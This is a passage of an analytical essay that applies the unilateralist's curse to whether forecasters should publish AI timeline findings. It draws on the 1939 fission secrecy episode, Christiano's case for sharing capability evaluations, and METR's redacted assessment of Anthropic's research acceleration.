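Consulting others about a finding can create a unilateralist situation where none existed, because it reveals the finding to them. Suppose only one forecaster has a harmful finding, with V = −1 and the same errors as in the standard example. If the forecaster shows it to four colleagues, and all five then follow their own estimates, the chance that somebody publishes it rises from 15.9% to 57.8%. Before revealing the finding, the forecaster therefore needs the colleagues to promise confidentiality and agree on how the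 group will decide.

Consulting others is easier before there is a finding to reveal. Cotra's survey was about a programme that hadn't yet produced any results. Epoch's rule also existed before the staff knew which publications they would be arguing about. The five groups in the earlier example could have agreed years in advance on what to do if the doubling time ever fell below three months. Once somebody has a finding, even a hypothetical question can reveal it. If a well-known forecaster suddenly asks colleagues what they would do about a doubling time of two months, they will guess that the forecaster has found one.

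### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues suggest voting rules that give a vote to everyone who could carry out the act, partly because that group is often easy to identify. But they have doubts about limiting the vote to this group. If three people can do something that affects millions, and two of them favour it while almost all the millions oppose it, it seems odd to count only the three. The group may also be biased, because people who decided long ago that the act was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it, and so they get no vote.

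AI forecasters are probably biased toward publishing, because people who think timeline forecasts are useless or harmful are unlikely to spend their careers making them. A poll of forecasters would therefore miss many of the likeliest opponents. Cotra asked a broader group, though everyone in it already worked on reducing the risk from AI. Staff at AI companies know better than most how their employers would react to a forecast, but many have a financial interest in that reaction. Critics of trend analysis might find that the forecast is wrong, which would be useful to know before deciding whether to release it. The public has the most at stake, but forecasters cannot consult the public without publishing the finding.

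The result of an imaginary vote can depend on who is included. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. Most people with clearance to read the documents presumably thought that leaking them would do more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, he would have had to conclude that the papers should stay secret. The American public and opponents of the war abroad might have wanted the papers released, but they couldn't leak them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the imaginary vote could include these outsiders too, which might avoid the conclusion that Ellsberg should have kept quiet.

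Widening the vote in this way makes the rule easier to abuse, because someone who can choose whose votes to imagine can nearly always find a group that agrees with them. But a narrow vote can protect insiders at everyone else's expense. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a mafia cartel, where the rest of society may be better off if each boss is quick to leave without consulting the others. Employees of an AI company who see internal evidence of rapid progress are closer to Ellsberg's position than to that of an independent writer with public data. Their colleagues are the easiest people to consult, but may also have the strongest reasons to prefer silence.

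### People who publish anyway

Consultation restrains only those who agree to accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a project to alter the climate. Four agree to hold a vote and accept the result. The fifth also wants to vote, but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding it from the vote, because the other four are giving up some freedom and it is not. Exclusion might also encourage nations to cooperate in future, but it wouldn't stop the fifth nation from acting.

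If five of ten forecasters commit to not publishing and the other five follow their own estimates, the chance that a harmful finding (V = −1) is published falls only from 82% to 58%. If the first five instead vote and publish only when a majority is in favour, the chance is about 59%. Six of the ten would have to stay silent to lower it to 50%, and nine to lower it to 16%.

An agreement that only some forecasters join still prevents some harm. In the same model, the five who stay outside it would almost certainly publish a useful finding (V = +1), so the five who join give up very little. But this calculation assumes that those who join are as keen to publish as those who refuse. In practice, the forecasters keenest to publish are the least likely to join, so the agreement mostly restrains people who would not have published anyway.

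### The physicists of 1939

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to organise this kind of agreement in the year that Rotblat decided on his own to keep quiet. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed what happened from letters, telegrams and interviews. Szilard had realised by 1934 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible if some element gave off two neutrons when struck by one. He took out a patent and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought that his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

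In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium atoms could split. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the subject secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, with a chance of about 10%, and that their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% isn't remote if they might die of it. Fermi and Szilard both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

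Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about other matters and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that splitting uranium released neutrons. According to Weart, only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment at the time.

The Columbia physicists had meanwhile found the neutrons too and sent papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller argued for withholding the papers. Fermi disagreed but said he would accept the majority's wish, and he arranged for the journal to delay publication. This was moral deference, but it ended when he heard about the French paper and thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons each split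 released.

At the end of March, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to the French team. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted it would work but went along with it, and a group in Washington promised to withhold its future results.

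Joliot refused because he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact. As far as he knew, only two refugees supported it. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have been more persuasive. The French team also feared losing credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. They doubted that papers circulating in four countries would stay out of German hands, and they had read a press report that wrongly suggested the Americans had already announced the main result.

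The attempt at secrecy also confused its own supporters. Szilard recalled that Rabi visited Illinois, found that a physicist there knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that the secret was out. In fact, Szilard had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy. By Szilard's account, the head of the Columbia department decided to publish partly because of this mistake.

On 22 April the French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per split, though the true figure is about 2.5. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Weart calls the failure disastrous, but V is hard to judge even in hindsight because the paper set off official research on both sides of the coming war.

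MIRI's *New report* (2015), on Szilard's forecasts and his attempts to reduce the danger, counts his secrecy efforts outside the patent as fairly successful until Joliot's refusal largely ended them, because they kept many sensitive results out of print. Weart shows that the efforts revived a year later. In 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and persuaded a Princeton physicist to hold back one that, without its author realising, pointed to the easiest route to a bomb. Fermi and a student measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found the figure very low, which made carbon suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but kept it secret after the head of department asked too. German scientists later got the measurement wrong and gave up on carbon.

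Szilard also addressed the problem of credit by suggesting a special fund to top up the salaries of young physicists who gave up publications, since they hadn't yet made their names. Nothing came of the idea, but a committee eventually succeeded. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee let the harmless ones through, and told the physicists whose papers it held back that it expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates. Within a few weeks it controlled everything that American physicists published on the subject, without any help from the government.

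Breit could do this because nearly all important American physics papers went through a single journal editor, who had agreed to help, and because few laboratories could do the experiments. An AI forecaster can work from public data and publish without an editor. The physicists had also come to agree about the danger, whereas people still disagree about whether faster AI is good. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. When Lawrence wrote this, the German army had nearly defeated France.

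## The case for publishing

By the summer of 1940, American physicists agreed that publishing their research was dangerous. AI safety researchers have never agreed that publishing measurements and forecasts of AI is dangerous, and many think such work makes the world safer. They also think worries like the unilateralist's curse have made their colleagues too secretive.

### Who learns something new

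In 2023, at the request of ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the case for sharing. He had supported the team's work from the start, and wanted it to publish much more about what existing AI systems could and couldn't do. He wanted this to include its test tasks, its results, and even small design improvements if the team couldn't explain a result without revealing them. He was thinking mainly of agents, systems in which a language model plans and carries out a task step by step.

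His argument depends on who learns from such a publication. People who build language models work with them every day and already have a good sense of their abilities, but legislators and scientists in other fields don't. Outsiders therefore learn a lot from a published measurement, while the people most responsible for the pace of AI learn little.

Christiano expected better information to change what people do. A company that underestimates its own model will spend too little on protecting it from theft. Even a careful company can wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments react to evidence of dangerous abilities, and Christiano thought such evidence would have more effect on policy than on investment. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

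He accepted that sharing would also speed up AI. Some people would realize they had underestimated the technology and invest more, and some researchers would learn which weaknesses to fix. But companies were already growing fast enough to run short of chips and trained staff, so extra enthusiasm would achieve less and less. Several people also tend to discover the same new technique. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently found the trick of having this early large language model write out its reasoning.

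Christiano also doubted that a day of acceleration costs a full day. Investment today uses up easy improvements that somebody would otherwise have made later, so later progress is slower. For agents, he guessed that speeding up AI by one day now would give back half a day later, though he was sympathetic to anything from zero to 0.9. He also guessed that a day is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, because researchers can then study the dangerous systems themselves. With those guesses, the loss and the gain cancel:

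−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.

If AI gave back 0.9 of a day, the gain would be 0.8, and if it gave back nothing, the loss would be 1.

Christiano estimated that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. He called this a wild guess, and it is hard to treat it as anything firmer, since he had measured neither the benefits nor the harm. The half-day figure is also outdated. It relies on the assumption that companies were neglecting agents while they spent billions on larger models, and agents are now among their main products.

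His claim about who learns something has held up better. As Mowshowitz points out, anyone who looked only at public models in 2026 could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic's staff already had data on the company's unreleased models, and once METR's assessment of Anthropic added that data, the explanation no longer worked. The assessment also surprised experts. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a large one.

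Christiano was writing mostly about tests of existing systems, but he also wanted people to understand how AI's abilities were likely to change, and forecasts are meant to help with that. A forecast also gives competitors less help than a detailed test report would.

### A majority in favour

Christiano agreed that a small group shouldn't do something that most informed people consider too risky. But he thought most AI safety researchers favoured sharing, and that most effective altruists, members of a movement for doing good as effectively as possible, might too. He expected effective altruists to be among the most sceptical. He said he would have more doubts if he learned that most of some relevant community opposed sharing.

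Cotra's survey in the same year gives Christiano some support, since 25 of its 30 respondents leaned towards a programme of this kind. He also pointed out that nobody had written a clear case against sharing that dealt with arguments like his. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who think a subject is dangerous to discuss may also think it is dangerous to explain why.

He added that staying silent is also a risk, because keeping the public ignorant of what AI can do might end in catastrophe. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, this is a reason to expect a typical finding to be useful. The thresholds given earlier assume that findings are worth nothing on average. If they are instead worth +1 on average, with the same spread, about 84% of them are useful. A lone forecaster should then publish any finding with an estimate above −1, because a single unfavourable estimate has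 to be weighed against the fact that most findings are useful.

With five forecasters who can't talk to each other, the best threshold is still about +0.7, compared with 1.13 before, because the silence of four other people is a stronger warning when most findings deserve publication. Five forecasters using that threshold would still publish a useful finding (V = +1) 99% of the time. They would publish a harmful one (V = −1) about 20% of the time, compared with 57.8% if each followed their own estimate. So the curse remains even if Christiano is right about the average publication. His argument does lower the threshold for publishing, and if he is also right about the majority, a forecaster who publishes is following the group's judgment anyway.

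Jaime Sevilla took a similar position in 2022, while explaining Epoch's rule that staff could object to a publication. He thought that in AI safety "the pendulum has swung too far" towards caution. He doubted that talk about scaling up AI would lead large companies to invest much more, because they already had huge incentives to do so. He also thought that people trying to make AI safe needed the best guesses of those who spent the most time on the question. Sevilla still held forecasters responsible for harm their work might do, and wished that more people in AI thought about it. He wanted somewhat more openness than the field had, and that is compatible with believing in the curse.

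### When one objection is enough

The blogger Zack Davis suspected that people sometimes cited the unilateralist's curse to justify censorship whose real purpose was to protect some group's power. In 2020 Davis pointed out that the paper on the curse also discusses vetoes. A review board member who blocks a post that all the other reviewers consider fine is acting unilaterally, just like an author who publishes a post that everyone else considers harmful.

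Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and illustrate it with a Norse myth. The god Baldr can leave the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he has to stay. The mathematics is the same as for publication, with the sign reversed. A reviewer wrongly blocks a useful finding when an error pulls their estimate below zero, which happens with probability F(−V). If any one of N reviewers can block it, the chance that somebody does is

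1 − (1 − F(−V))^N.

With V = +1 and the usual errors, a single reviewer blocks the useful finding 15.9% of the time. If any one of five reviewers can block it, the chance rises to 57.8%, and with ten it is 82%. These are also the chances that a harmful finding gets published when anyone can publish it.

In return, the five reviewers let almost nothing harmful through. A finding with V = −1 is published only if all five mistakenly approve it, which happens about once in 10,000 times. But averaged over all findings, a group in which anyone can block achieves 53% of the best possible benefit, the same as a group in which anyone can publish and less than the 71% that one person deciding alone would achieve.

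This is the same curse, so it doesn't count against the curse itself, but it does count against one obvious remedy, giving everyone a veto. Under the principle of conformity, people with a veto should use it less often than their own judgment suggests. In the model, each of five reviewers should object only if their estimate is below −1.13. They would then block a useful finding 8.0% of the time and let a harmful one through 5.1% of the time. One of Davis's readers proposed a simpler solution, having the reviewers vote. A majority vote of five would block the useful finding only 3.1% of the time.

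Davis also suggested that forum votes might be enough, because readers would quickly vote down a harmful post. Others replied that downvotes come too late for something like a person's home address. They would also come too late for a striking doubling time, which readers could copy elsewhere before the votes came in.

Epoch's rule formally avoided the problem because an objection wasn't a veto. But under such a rule, the prospect of an objection can still act as a veto if staff drop a project whenever they expect someone to object. The most worried colleague then decides what the organisation works on, even without raising an objection.

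A veto does much less damage when other people have the same finding. Suppose five organisations each have it, and each has five reviewers who can block publication. A useful finding (V = +1) would still come out 93.5% of the time, because only one of the five boards has to approve it, and a harmful one would come out about once in 2,000 times. These results are better than those of any five-person rule described earlier, but they rely on 25 separate judgments, and colleagues who share an office and an outlook won't really judge separately. One institute's veto therefore hardly matters for a doubling time calculated from public data, but it matters far more when a single organisation controls the evidence.

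### What METR could still publish

Anthropic controlled the evidence for METR's assessment of how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR had worked under stricter terms in an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have vetoed that review entirely. Anthropic didn't remove anything, and its feedback led only to small changes in wording and method, but the review relied solely on a report that Anthropic had written.

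For the November assessment, METR saw much more, including data on training runs and computing power, test scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. It also interviewed staff. This time Anthropic could redact material but couldn't veto the whole report. METR kept the right to disclose that the company had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them.

METR could still publish its estimate that the pace had doubled, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also reported that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. Forecasters needed that analysis badly, because a bottleneck would keep a doubled pace from becoming a quadrupled one.

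METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. Outsiders therefore got METR's conclusion but couldn't see most of the evidence they might have interpreted differently.

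METR contradicted the company despite the redactions. It published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic gave its reasons again in December to a committee of the British House of Commons. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. Cautious forecasters also give the second reason for withholding a timeline, but it is stronger here because details of how a company trains its models could help a rival far more than a doubling time would.

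The first reason violates the model's assumption that everyone cares only about the common good. Anthropic loses money if rivals learn its methods, so its estimate of V is probably biased towards withholding. Suppose an evaluator and a company must both approve the publication of a useful finding (V = +1). If both are unbiased, it is published 71% of the time. If commercial interest lowers the company's estimate by 1, it is published only 42% of the time. Redacting parts of a report does less harm than blocking all of it, but the bias works in the same direction. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed, because Anthropic removed the evidence that would show this.

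### Galileo and other mavericks

If the principle of conformity is good advice, history should contain many cases in which following it would have helped. In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues admit that this is far from clear. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues call it embarrassing for their argument that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped arguing that the Earth goes around the Sun.

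"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several replies to the objection that unilateral acts have often turned out well. People may remember the acts that succeeded and forget a larger number that did modest harm. Or humanity may have been lucky. The paper suggests that luck over several centuries is less implausible than it sounds, because all those acts may really have been a single bet on science and innovation, made repeatedly by different people, and one bet can easily pay off even if it was unwise.

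Their most important reply is that the curse may have offset another fault. If scholars in the past deferred far too much to authority, a tendency to act too often would have brought them closer to the right amount of dissent. Removing only the curse would therefore make things worse where people still defer too much.

Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this excessive deference has mostly disappeared from science. Scientists now win prizes for being original and first, so the curse may be more dangerous than it was in Galileo's time.

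David Hornbein, another blogger, disagrees. Hornbein thinks the forces that discourage people from acting alone are as strong as ever, including loyalty to friends, the tendency to go along with a group, and the loss of funding or promotion. In Hornbein's view, the hardest obstacle to progress is finding a better way of doing things, and a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress of every kind. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, Hornbein argues that people already understand the danger and that well-meaning individuals cause little of it. Someone who wants a forecaster to keep quiet should therefore describe the specific harm rather than rely on the curse.

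Hornbein's examples of good unilateralists fit the model less well than they seem to. Oskar Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman led people out of slavery. Both opposed people with monstrous aims, whereas the curse concerns people who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, is a closer match, but most of his colleagues thought he was wrong. They weren't withholding the same discovery for fear of its effects. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false, is famous for holding back an alarm, not for releasing information. None of the four cases shows what happens when several well-meaning people hold the same sensitive finding and one releases it.

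One of Hornbein's readers suggested "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally" as a compromise, meaning that people should form their own opinions and say what they think, but combine many opinions before doing anything important. The reader drew on forecasting research to argue that when forecasters who usually disagree reach the same answer, it deserves extra confidence, but only if they reached it independently. If nine people out of ten take their opinion from the same respected figure, a majority vote counts that person's opinion nine times.

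AI forecasters can't easily follow this advice, because the action in dispute is saying what they think. If each forecaster keeps their predicted date private until the others approve publishing it, nobody can compare the dates or find the mistakes in them.

The historical objection could completely defeat the case for holding back, not just lower the threshold for publishing. Suppose each of five forecasters undervalued publishing by 1.13 on average. Following their own judgment would already have the same effect as applying the best threshold. If they also applied that threshold, the chance of a useful finding being published would fall from 94.9% to 42%. Galileo's contemporaries seem to have had such a bias, but they faced the Inquisition, and history can't show whether AI forecasters have one too.

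### Claims that outsiders can't check

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made a harsher complaint in 2019. Taylor thought that people had incentives to exaggerate how soon advanced AI would arrive, and called the result an "AI timelines scam." Taylor recalled people saying that somebody careless would soon build human-level AI, that their own side therefore had to build it first, and that everyone should discuss strategy in private so that others didn't get the wrong ideas. Taylor thought these claims had little evidence behind them, and outsiders couldn't test them while the discussion stayed private.

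AI has advanced so quickly since then that the short timelines Taylor distrusted now look much more plausible. But the complaint about secrecy doesn't depend on who was right about the dates, because an institute that kept a forecast of slow progress private would be just as hard to correct.

Taylor accepted that people should sometimes keep technical details of a dangerous technology secret, but thought it unwise to keep strategy secret. Someone who wants to keep strategy secret must believe either that the interested public should have worse beliefs about AI, or that its beliefs are already exactly as good as they should be. The second is unlikely to be true, and anyone who believes the first gives the public reason to be suspicious. Taylor conceded that some individual discussions might do harm, but expected the good ones to outweigh them. Secrecy can also frighten people, and Taylor pointed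 out that countries spy on each other partly to avoid arms races that start because neither side knows what the other is planning.

A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that strategy often reveals technical facts. Suppose a forecaster expects powerful AI soon because two existing techniques would work well together. Publishing that reason invites somebody to combine them. The employee gave the example of the Space Shuttle, which the United States justified with clearly implausible claims about saving money. Soviet officials concluded that it must have a secret use, and built a copy to be ready when they found out what it was. There was none, but if there had been, they might have worked it out because the Americans seemed to have one.

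Another participant proposed that forecasters publish their dates and state how much those dates depend on reasons they won't share. This would protect the two techniques in the employee's example, but it wouldn't help if the feared harm is a race among investors, who react to the date. The same participant argued that secrecy makes least sense when a forecast is likely to be wrong, since wrong ideas are of little use to a competitor. But a wrong forecast that people believe can set off a race as easily as a right one.

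The participant's other points are harder to answer. Safety researchers who can't read each other's forecasts plan their work around mistaken dates, or waste time working out arguments that others have already made. People also find it harder to agree on a joint response without public forecasts.

Secrecy also tends to spread. When a reader asked Epoch how often staff objections had stopped a publication, someone downvoted the question because they thought it was bad policy to ask organisations about secret projects, since the organisations might have to lie. The voter later decided that this was overthinking it and withdrew the vote. But if people in a field hesitate even to ask such questions, they will struggle to find out whether they are being too cautious.

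One participant in the discussion of Taylor's essay worried that if even the reason for secrecy is dangerous to reveal, an honest researcher must either disclose the danger or lose everyone's trust. Someone replied that the researcher could show the information to a third party whom both sides trust, and that person could tell everyone else how dangerous it was.

Anthropic now does something similar. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial information. So Anthropic gives evaluators such as METR deep access and lets them report their evidence and conclusions. Evaluators can also judge the company's redactions. In October 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and found the redactions justified on balance.

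Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists should see as much of the evidence as possible. That way, they would have to trust only that an evaluator isn't lying, and not its judgment on difficult scientific questions. Without that evidence, nobody outside would notice if a company chose a friendly evaluator. Outside scientists also have different incentives from company staff, since they would suffer in a catastrophe but gain much less from faster progress.

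Cotra adds that AI companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from published documents, because social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately. But if a rival can copy a safety method from a detailed report, it may also be able to copy a faster way of doing research. Cotra accepts some redactions to protect companies' intellectual property, and notes that METR left its prompts and code out of one of its own reports. However, METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks later, fell well short of the ideal because of the redactions.

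Taylor's and Cotra's arguments count against any remedy that requires the public to trust a small group's word, including a private agreement among forecasters to stay silent. Such an agreement would need an end date, or at least someone outside the group who could check its reasons. The arguments do not affect the mathematics of the curse.

A dispute in December 2026 concerned that kind of check. The House of Commons committee had asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't hand over the redacted material. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

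The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. But Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. White's stated reasons are weaker against this request than against publication, because a committee that keeps the report confidential doesn't accelerate anyone's research. However, sharing the report with the committee would increase the number of people who could leak it.

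## Does publishing a forecast fit the model?

In the model built by Bostrom and colleagues, each additional person who could release a finding makes a mistaken release more likely. One release is enough to make the finding public, people's errors are independent and unbiased, and nobody can take a publication back. The advice to treat other people's silence as a warning also depends on those people having looked at the finding and decided against releasing it. Some AI forecasts come close to meeting these conditions, but others fall so far short that a forecaster who followed the model's advice would withhold them for no good reason.

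### A thousand buttons

Suppose a thousand thoughtful people each have a button that would wipe out every mosquito on Earth, and each knows about the others. Pressing a button makes a difference only if the other 999 have decided not to press. Before pressing, each person should therefore ask how good a world without mosquitoes would be if 999 sensible people had all decided against it.

If only one person had a button, the evidence about mosquitoes would be the same, but nobody else would have had a chance to decline. The owner would therefore have no other judgments to infer and should press if the expected value is positive. The owner could still be wrong, but the unilateralist's curse would not apply.

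Suppose that losing mosquitoes would be a disaster (V = −3) and that errors have a standard deviation of 1, as before. A sole owner would press by mistake about once in 740 cases, but if a thousand owners each followed their own judgment, at least one would press 74% of the time.

Many AI trends resemble the thousand buttons, because anyone with a spreadsheet could analyse them in an afternoon. ErnestScribbler recomputed the doubling time using METR's public code and data. Epoch AI found a speed-up in measures that included an index of its own, and dated the speed-up to about 2024, when companies began releasing models trained to reason before answering. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked for a more recent speed-up in indices from Epoch and Anthropic and in METR's time horizons.

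Even a public trend can depend on details that few people have. ErnestScribbler suspected that METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for the data to check this, so only METR could have published the finding.

Counting everyone who has seen a finding can also overstate how many could publish it. Eleven people contributed to the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, but they published it as one organisation. They count as one forecaster in the model unless one of them would have been willing to post the results alone.

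Publishing findings based on private data is closer to pressing the model's single button, but forecasters can easily overestimate how exclusive their knowledge is. METR spent months examining Anthropic's internal data before it reported that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. Cotra points out that in the same week, Anthropic stated in the paperwork for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Investors could therefore read a version of the news without METR's report.

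### Whether one post is enough

Bostrom and colleagues assume that an act has the same value whoever carries it out. This is reasonable for sulphate particles, which cool the planet equally well whichever country releases them. A forecast's effect, however, depends on who reads it and whether they believe it.

METR's time-horizon chart has a very large audience for the field. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. The news agency AP (2026) reported METR's assessment of Anthropic on the day it came out, and a San Diego television station carried the story. ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, by contrast, had a score of 3 and no comments soon after it appeared on LessWrong. A post that drew so little attention seems unlikely to start a race among investors.

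The curse becomes much weaker if readers ignore a finding until they have seen it in two places. In the standard example of five forecasters, at least one publishes a harmful finding (V = −1) 57.8% of the time, but at least two publish it only 18% of the time. At least two would still publish a useful finding (V = +1) 99.7% of the time. Sceptical readers can therefore provide much of the protection that forecasters would provide by following the principle of conformity, while missing very few useful findings.

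An obscure post can find a larger audience later. Everyone who reads it can pass the finding on, so one small publication can increase the number of people able to spread it on their own from a handful to hundreds. According to Transformer, researchers, engineers and businesspeople have endlessly reposted screenshots of METR's graph. An independent writer with few followers can't count on staying obscure, especially if the post contains a chart that readers can understand at a glance.

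Wording also affects how readers understand a published estimate. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a significant speed-up of its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, in which the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Less than two" and "about two" are both fair descriptions of 1.97, but they would give a reader different ideas of how close the threshold was.

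The later coverage of METR's assessment differed even more. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thought the finding significant, but explained that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it dropped to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. On the same day, Cotra published a naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year. Both posts drew on the same public document, but they would probably affect a nervous investor or a busy legislator differently.

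A forecaster therefore has more than two options, and each version of a finding has its own V. The institute in the earlier example, which feared a rush among investors, could have published a range and explained its weaknesses instead of publishing a single striking number. If a trend is going to come out anyway, a careful forecaster also has a reason to publish first, because otherwise someone else will choose the wording.

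### What silence reveals

A forecaster who imagines the decisive case, in which nobody else publishes, is supposed to treat the others' silence as evidence that V is low. But people can be silent without having judged V at all. They may not have noticed the trend, may have had no time to write it up, or may have assumed that METR would eventually do so.

The reaction to METR's assessment suggests that experts overlook a great deal. Six weeks earlier, in the documentation for one of its models, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up. Mowshowitz was surprised that the assessment came as news to so many people, including METR's own staff. Readers who had missed the earlier figure, or had not thought through what it implied, kept quiet for that reason rather than out of caution.

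Suppose four other forecasters have certainly seen a finding, and each would publish it if their own estimate of V were above zero. Each stays silent 84% of the time if the finding is harmful (V = −1) and 16% of the time if it is useful (V = +1). One person's silence is therefore about 5 times as likely if the finding is harmful as if it is useful, and silence from all four is nearly 800 times as likely.

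If each of the four has only an even chance of having noticed the finding, each stays silent 92% of the time when it is harmful and 58% of the time when it is useful. Four silences then favour "harmful" by only about 6 to 1. If each has a one-in-five chance of having noticed, the ratio is less than 2 to 1.

The best threshold for publishing is lower when the other forecasters may not have noticed the finding. For five forecasters who have all seen it, the threshold was 1.13. It drops to about 0.7 if each of the others has an even chance of having noticed, and to about 0.3 if the chance is one in five. A forecaster who spots something in data released that morning should apply only a small adjustment, because hardly anybody else will have had time to look. If the same pattern has been visible for a year in a chart that the whole field watches, the fact that nobody has published it is much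 harder to dismiss.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

In the model, each forecaster's error is independent of the others'. With five forecasters and V = −1, the risk of publication is then 57.8%. If all five make exactly the same error, either all of them publish or none do, so the risk is the same as for a single forecaster, 15.9%.

Real errors probably fall between these extremes. The risk is 41% if half of the variance in the errors comes from something the five forecasters have in common, and about 30% if four fifths does. Shared errors also make the group more likely to miss a useful finding, because it has fewer independent chances to recognise one. Five forecasters with independent errors almost never miss a finding with V = +1, but five with identical errors miss it 16% of the time.

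Forecasters at the AI Futures Project and elsewhere use METR's benchmark, which the Project has called the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Naam argues that forecasts built on such extrapolations all overshoot. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, Naam finds that the task lengths projected from METR's chart are 41 times longer than Google's internal data support. The AI Futures Project's original scenario, *AI 2027*, overshoots OpenAI's and Google's data by factors of 111 and 114, respectively. If Naam is right, five people who extended the chart separately would all have made the same mistake.

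However, the errors in the model are about the value of publishing, and an error about the date of powerful AI is only one part of such an error. Two forecasters can trust the same faulty chart and still disagree about whether governments or investors will react to it more strongly. Their guesses about those reactions may also be correlated, since people in a small field read the same essays and talk to the same colleagues. Nobody seems to have measured how closely such judgments agree when forecasters have the same finding.

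In the example of the five groups, four decided against publishing and one in favour, so their errors can't have been identical. Such a disagreement is a sign that the curse is at work. But if the four had all relied on the same influential essay about AI hype, their opposition would have been little more evidence than one person's opinion, and the writer would have had less reason to give way.

### Credit, money and blame

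Forecasters may also share a bias. If all five overrate publishing by half a standard deviation, the risk of releasing the harmful finding rises from 57.8% to 84%. If they all underrate it by the same amount, the risk falls to 29%, and at least one of them would still publish a useful finding 99.7% of the time. But the risk grows with the number of forecasters. With twelve or thirteen who all underrate publishing by this much, it is about the same as with five unbiased ones.

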